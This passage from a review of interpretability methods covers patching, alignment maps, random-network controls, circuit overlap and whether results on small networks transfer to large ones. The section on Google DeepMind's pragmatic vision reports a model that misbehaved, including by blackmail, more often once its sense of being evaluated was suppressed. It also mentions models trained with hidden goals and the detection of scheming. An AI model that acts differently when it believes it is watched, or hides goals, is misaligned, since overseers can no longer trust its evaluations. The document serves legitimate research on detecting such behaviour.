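The reply's argument about the toy network is less convincing. Wu, Geiger and colleagues apply the removal test to h₃, the unit that carries the input's effect to the output. Removing its ineffective part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃. But Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. The mixed direction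 also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the ineffective part leaves both vectors pointing along it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the removal test works.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units can make the two directions exchange roles. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

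Proofs can settle part of this dispute in small networks. A verifier could prove that h₂ is 0 for every input, so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in a normal run. A rule against impossible states would therefore reject the mixed direction's patch. It would also reject the accepted patch of h₃, which produces (1, 0, 5), because h₁ and h₃ are always equal in normal runs. Researchers still have to decide which artificial states make a fair test, and they should do so before they see the results.

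### Mappings that can fit any program

Distributed alignment search looks for variables along straight directions. The theory behind it, *causal abstraction*, is more permissive and allows any reversible *alignment map* φ, which translates activations into new coordinates. To swap a variable, the researcher copies its new coordinates from one input's run to another's, then applies φ in reverse.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test worthless. If there is no limit on φ, any program for a task matches any network that performs the task, as long as four further conditions hold:

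- There are only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers, which is true of text.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the program's variables in the right order.

A map with this much freedom can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can store the program's output after each swap and return activations that produce it. Suppose a layer holds a different number, from 0 to 3, for each combination of two binary inputs. There are 16 ways to label the four numbers "yes" or "no", one for every possible yes/no function of the inputs. Finding one of these functions in the layer is therefore no evidence that the network calculates it.

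Sutter and colleagues tested this on the "Mary and John" task with Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their program has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

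The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. But the scores come from examples outside the map's training data, so memorization alone can't explain them. One exception was a program that begins by copying its first input. When the researchers tested it in a small network that compares pairs of vectors, even complex maps stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. In practice, a flexible map can fit many wrong programs, but not necessarily all of them.

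The obvious remedy is to limit the map's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the limit. Researchers had the same debate about *probes*, classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorize, and others proposed reporting how its accuracy rises with its complexity. The second approach suits alignment maps well because it shows readers whether a program fits under a simple map or only under a very complicated one.

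A compiled network is a stronger test. The compiler's labels give a correct map, so researchers can check whether a method recovers it and measure how complex a map has to be before wrong programs fit equally well. However, the Tracr compiler gives every variable its own direction, so linear maps always suffice. The results would not show whether trained networks store variables this simply.

### Controls that should fail

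The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model. Some of its activations were nominally correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success.

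A correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success needs another explanation. Even a random network can give different words different activations, so a probe may learn which words appear in positive reviews. Its success therefore doesn't show that BERT computes whether a review is positive. Running the same analysis on a random network of the same design helps prevent this mistake, because a result is evidence about training only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. Random Pythia models scored 100%, so the same score in trained ones is uninformative by this standard. The addition study by Lu and colleagues provides much stronger evidence, because its search scored no better than chance on an untrained network.

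Researchers can also randomize a single block of the network or use a partly trained version. A harder control is a network that gives the same answers by a different mechanism, as in Lžičař's experiment with two compiled networks. Known ground truth helps here because a correct compiler guarantees that the control lacks the proposed mechanism, while nobody can be sure of this with an ordinary trained network.

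Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used circuits for other tasks as controls. They studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to score the model's parts and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples.

When the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, the circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the task. For most tasks, switching off the task's circuit also reduced accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size and composition. But the circuits failed a more demanding control, because switching off another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points.

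Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but the median overlap between an example's circuit and the task's circuit was only 3.9%.

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, a method that replaces the slope in EAP-IG with a different measure of importance. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts in both by the number in either. The overlap was 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

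Low specificity doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, because a model may need the same MLPs for everything. But a researcher who calls a set of components "the addition circuit" should show that damaging those components harms addition more than it harms other tasks.

### Choices hidden in a comparison

A minor choice in the software can change whether two networks appear to share a circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* studies transformers that predict the next step in short Lean proofs. The researchers generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which tasks combined simpler ones. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary network with those in a network where training had kept 75% of the weights at zero.

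The overlap was high when the software used a fixed rule to choose between heads with equal scores, but it fell sharply when the software chose at random. Suppose 100 heads are tied in each of two unrelated networks. The two lists will be identical if the software always takes the first ten, but they will share only one head on average if it picks ten at random. The overlap was also low when the researchers compared groups of connections instead of heads, and in some cases it was close to a random baseline.

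Other findings were more stable. When the researchers repeated the extraction, the same training conditions tended to produce the larger circuits. In one set of networks, they switched off the components that appeared only in circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy fell on those proofs but stayed mostly intact on the simpler ones. Li and Subramani failed to find this kind of specificity for whole components.

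The paper recommends that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others. With small networks, they could also try every reasonable combination of these choices and report the full range of results. Proofs help less here because a verifier can certify each circuit separately, but "similar" has no meaning until someone chooses how to compare them.

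### More than one right answer

Fixing the hypothesis and the mapping in advance may still leave more than one explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that one circuit can fit several programs and one program can fit several circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random. In the six-part toy network from Hadad and colleagues, 16 of the 64 possible circuits are faithful on every input, and five of those are subset-minimal.

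*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. In *underspecification*, the evidence is too limited to choose between them, as when the only data are inputs and outputs. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. The paper recommends restricting the permitted explanations in the first case and making more targeted interventions in the second. If a network contains two such mechanisms, a complete explanation has to include both.

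Adding requirements for a good circuit doesn't always narrow the candidates to one. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can pass all three tests in a well-known formal set, for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, even though a smaller circuit passes them too. Removing components even makes some incomplete circuits complete.

Finding every suitable circuit is also difficult. A network with 20 parts has about a million possible circuits, and the 34-neuron MNIST network has about 17 billion, each of which might need its own proof. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that a version of the problem is computationally hard even without many practical obstacles, and that approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*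 (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines a range of questions about circuits, and some of its proofs use Clique, the problem of finding a group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. A fast method for those circuit questions would also solve Clique quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

These results concern the hardest cases, so a particular small network may still be easy. But they are a good reason to expect tools to use shortcuts and return one circuit without showing that it is the only one.

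If a network has several correct explanations, a benchmark should accept all of them. For the smallest networks, a program could list every circuit, prove which ones are faithful and minimal, and give full marks to a tool that finds any of those. A tool that claims its circuit is the only correct one should lose marks if another is also faithful and minimal.

Sun and Toneva propose a broader definition, under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method estimates this without needing the explanations to be written down. It makes a variant of each network by changing parts outside the circuit, then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other network. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if each is closer half the time.

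On the "Mary and John" task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But the method requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If the proposed circuit is wrong, changing those parts may alter the mechanism, so that the variants are no longer equivalent to the original.

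Another approach defines equivalence by the questions an explanation must answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that should predict the network's responses to a chosen set of inputs and interventions. If the questions are only about outputs, networks P and Q have equivalent explanations, but a question about setting p to zero distinguishes them. In a small network, a proof or an exhaustive run can establish whether two explanations agree on every question in the set. Neither can determine which questions belong in the set, because someone who wants to predict the network's outputs needs fewer distinctions than someone who plans to edit its weights.

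## Do results on small networks carry over to large ones?

Most researchers who build interpretability tools want to use them on language models with billions of parameters, where they have no known circuit to compare the tool's output against. Testing a tool on a small network helps them only if the result indicates how well the tool works on a large one.

*InterpBench* claims that a tool that can't recover accurate circuits in its tiny models won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. It claims much less about tools that succeed. Each of its models performs a single algorithm, while a language model handles many subtasks to predict the next word, so a tool could do well on the benchmark and still fail on a large model. HyVE gives an example in which Gemini wrote the best descriptions of small circuits but got seven of ten components wrong in Llama-3-8B.

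### When a failure counts

Jonas and Kording used the argument from failure in their study of the 6502 chip. The chip should be easier to understand than a brain because it has only 3,510 transistors, all of one type, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can record or change anything in the simulation. Yet several methods, including lesioning, gave poor results.

Neuroscientists often look for neurons whose activity varies with something an animal sees. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five they display is directly involved in setting that brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. The results correctly showed that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, but they also showed communication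 between two independent parts of the decoder and, in one game, did not show the accumulator's effect on the registers.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" asks how methods that fail on a simple processor could work on a brain. It partly excuses the failure because starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and suggests that lesioning might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

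A tool that fails on a small network can be expected to fail on a large one only if the small network is easier for it in every way that matters. Sparse autoencoders are a clear exception, because they are meant for models with many overlapping features. InterpBench's model for the "Mary and John" task has a 64-dimensional residual stream and a circuit with only three steps, so a sparse autoencoder has little to separate. It could do badly there and still be useful on a much larger model.

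The unusually small gradients of InterpBench's models may explain why edge attribution patching (EAP) scores poorly on them. Researchers could test this by training some of the models for less time, checking that their gradients are larger, and running EAP again. If EAP still scored poorly, small gradients would no longer explain the failure.

### Do the same tools come out on top?

If small networks are a good guide, tools that do well on them should also do well on ordinary networks. InterpBench provides only limited evidence of this, because its comparison with ordinary networks used a single tool, ACDC, and so didn't test whether several tools would rank in the same order on both kinds of network.

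Mueller and colleagues provide more direct evidence in MIB. They ran ten versions of circuit discovery on a model they had trained to follow a known circuit for the "Mary and John" task, and on pretrained models doing the same task. For the trained model, the table gives the AUROC for recovering the known circuit (higher is better). For the pretrained GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, it gives the distance from perfect faithfulness (0 is best).

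| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging slopes between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with optimized replacements | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging slopes between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
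| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Whole-component version of EAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Whole-component version of EAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The best method on the known circuit was also among the best on both pretrained models. But on GPT-2, the second-best method on the known circuit was about ten times as far from perfect faithfulness as the leading methods.

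A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relationship. For the rankings of the ten methods, it is about 0 between the known-circuit model and GPT-2, 0.65 between the known-circuit model and Qwen, and 0.47 between GPT-2 and Qwen. So the ranking on the known-circuit model predicted the ranking on Qwen at least as well as the ranking on GPT-2 did. Ten methods are too few for precise correlations, but the results suggest that rankings can change a lot even between ordinary models.

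Exact patching is the hardest case for the argument from failure. It measures each edge's effect directly, while EAP only estimates it. It scored worst on the known circuit and best on GPT-2, so screening methods on the known circuit would have ruled it out. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have scored badly on the known circuit because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, but that may not fully explain the result. Its AUROC of 0.28 means that it usually ranked circuit edges below other edges, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.72. An error this consistent seems more likely to come from a quirk of the model or the software than from too few examples.

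The difference in scoring also complicates the comparison. On the pretrained models, the faithfulness test replaces values outside the circuit with values from another prompt. This favours methods that search with the same kind of replacement, as Mueller and colleagues expected. That bias may explain why EAP with average values did so much worse on GPT-2. Reporting faithfulness for the known-circuit model too would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring rather than the networks.

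Results don't always carry over between networks with known circuits, either. EAP came last on InterpBench's 16 main models, but on this model it scored 0.73 to 0.78, similar to EAP-IG. So a tool's score on one known circuit is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

### Looking for a carry in a language model

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can succeed on a small network without that success transferring to larger ones. Lu and colleagues used it on a transformer with about 404,000 parameters and found a direction for the carry in binary addition, with a score of 0.96. Mueller and colleagues looked for a similar variable in language models that add two-digit numbers.

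For example, 17 + 25 has a carry from the ones column, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a model stores the carry as a separate variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1, which has eight billion parameters, DAS produced the predicted answer for 65% of swaps in the best layer. In Gemma-2, which has two billion, DAS did so for 35%, and no method exceeded 44%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success.

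DAS can work on models of this size. On multiple-choice questions, it found a variable for the position of the right answer in all three models tested, scoring 91% to 100% in the best layer. The language models may therefore add without using a carry, or they may store the carry in a form that linear directions can't capture. Lu and colleagues could test a program derived from theory, but nobody has an equivalent description of how Llama adds to test against.

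More flexible methods might find a carry that DAS misses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results at locating variables on MIB. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can fit almost any program to a network, even a random one. A higher score from such a method would need a control on an untrained model before it counted as evidence of a carry.

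### Testing a newer tool on GPT-2

Researchers can also try a tool built for large models on a smaller, well-studied one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to imitate a language model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers introduced the method in 2025 to trace how features interact in language models.

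Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on the smallest version of GPT-2 and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire wanted to know whether the transcoder would reveal the same mechanism.

It did so only partly. Several influential features promoted large numbers, as expected, but others didn't fit the earlier account:

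- The strongest feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, regardless of the starting year. It would favour 62 even after 90.
- One feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison.
- One feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, but still ranked 14th of 137 in influence.
- One feature promoted even years after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

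Goodfire notes the differences but concludes that the results validate the transcoder's ability to find interesting structure. That standard is generous, because Goodfire picked features with especially clear or interesting interpretations and didn't specify in advance what would count as failure. It also chose the features using a single prompt, and acknowledges that averaging over many prompts might remove some of the irrelevant ones.

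The extra features could be mistakes, or they could be parts of the mechanism that the earlier researchers missed, since they only partly explained how GPT-2 does the task. An easy partial check is to see whether GPT-2 itself tends to give even years higher probability after odd starting years. If it does, the transcoder has probably found a real part of the mechanism. If it doesn't, the feature may be an artefact, or another part of the model may cancel its effect. In a compiled network, one could check the program to see whether the feature belonged there.

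### Are models with known answers enough?

In most of machine learning, researchers can test new ideas on benchmarks with known answers and quickly rule out poor ones. Interpretability lacks such a safeguard. In an online discussion of why, one of InterpBench's developers proposed requiring new methods to work on models with known mechanisms. The main question would then be whether those models were realistic enough.

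The reply was that this question is hard to settle, because researchers who train a model realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, while those who force it to learn a particular algorithm have to worry about whether the algorithm and the training are realistic. The person who replied agreed that models with known answers were valuable, but cautioned that researchers couldn't trust InterpBench scores as much as those of ordinary benchmarks. MIB's changing rankings support that caution.

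### Large models now or small models first?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have largely moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for judging tools by their performance on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a real safety goal. It doesn't include toy models or GPT-2 among its recommended starting points, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalize. It says such work can be valuable but needs a stronger argument that the findings will matter.

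Its main example is a problem that no small network could have revealed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

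But nobody knows how often the model would have misbehaved if it had believed the situations were real, so there is no correct rate to compare with the 8%. The tool was useful, but its result depended on the choice of direction. Google DeepMind mentions that several other directions also stopped the model from talking about being evaluated but didn't lead to blackmail, one of the behaviours in question.

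Researchers can also test interpretability tools on a large model by training it to have a hidden goal. In one study that Google DeepMind describes, researchers did this and challenged others, who didn't know the goal, to find it. This tests tools at a more relevant scale, but it can't show whether a tool has found the right circuit, because the researchers know the goal but not how the model implements it.

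*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding models. It argues that behaviour alone may not distinguish between hypotheses, for example about whether a model is scheming. It also argues that future models will probably be very different, and that a method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

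The essay proposes understanding a model like GPT-1 first, then using the lessons to understand one like GPT-2. According to the essay, a 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from models trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models contain equally simple circuits.

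One reader proposed starting even smaller, with one-layer models, and moving to two and then four layers only after fully understanding them. ARC's unfinished work on a network with 432 parameters suggests that this could take a long time. Another reader objected that people can't keep track of every detail of a large model, and that to answer even one question about it reliably, researchers must rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. This is difficult because of *self-repair*, where other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one.

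Spending years on small models first makes more sense if there is good evidence that their mechanisms recur in larger ones. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores provide some such evidence within a family of models, but much less between GPT-2 and Pythia.

Other researchers think interpretability should aim at debugging, which means finding the part of a network responsible for a failure, changing it, and certifying that the change works. Certification requires claims such as "this part never activates a forbidden feature on any input in this domain". Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish such a claim, so they argue that interpretability needs formal methods.

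They don't expect to prove that a whole language model is safe. Software engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash either, but they can prove that particular routines handle memory safely. A proof about part of a large model would also avoid the problem of transfer, because it would apply directly to that model. Such a proof would be hard to get, because even some transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters are still difficult for current verifiers.

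### Can AI write the missing proofs?

AI has recently made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The contributors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked on compact proofs for neural networks.

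The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for all inputs under 64 MB, within a model of the computer. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, an average of about 750,000 per entry point.

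Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The same would be true of proofs about neural networks, but there are two further obstacles.

The first difficulty is deciding what to prove. Almost any program should run without crashing, and the fuzz tests already specified where to check that. But a neural network can run without crashing and still give terrible answers, so someone has to define a good answer precisely. This is easy for the maximum of two numbers but very hard for a helpful reply to a question. To verify an explanation of a mechanism, researchers also need a precise statement of that explanation, which is usually what they are trying to find.

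The second obstacle is the length of the proof. Programmers divide software into functions and loops, and usually have a reason to expect each part to work. A proof can follow that structure. Training may not leave a similar structure in a network's weights, so a proof may have to consider an enormous number of cases or use very loose bounds. A better proof writer can find a short proof faster, but only if one exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short proof when random errors in a network happen to cancel out.

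AI could still make compact proofs a fairer test of explanations by searching for improvements like Gross and colleagues' averaging trick. If a long search produced only a poor bound, that would be stronger evidence against the explanation than one person's failed attempt.

Compiled networks are a natural place to start because the RASP program specifies what each part should do, and the compiler records where each variable is stored. These give the proof a precise goal and a structure.
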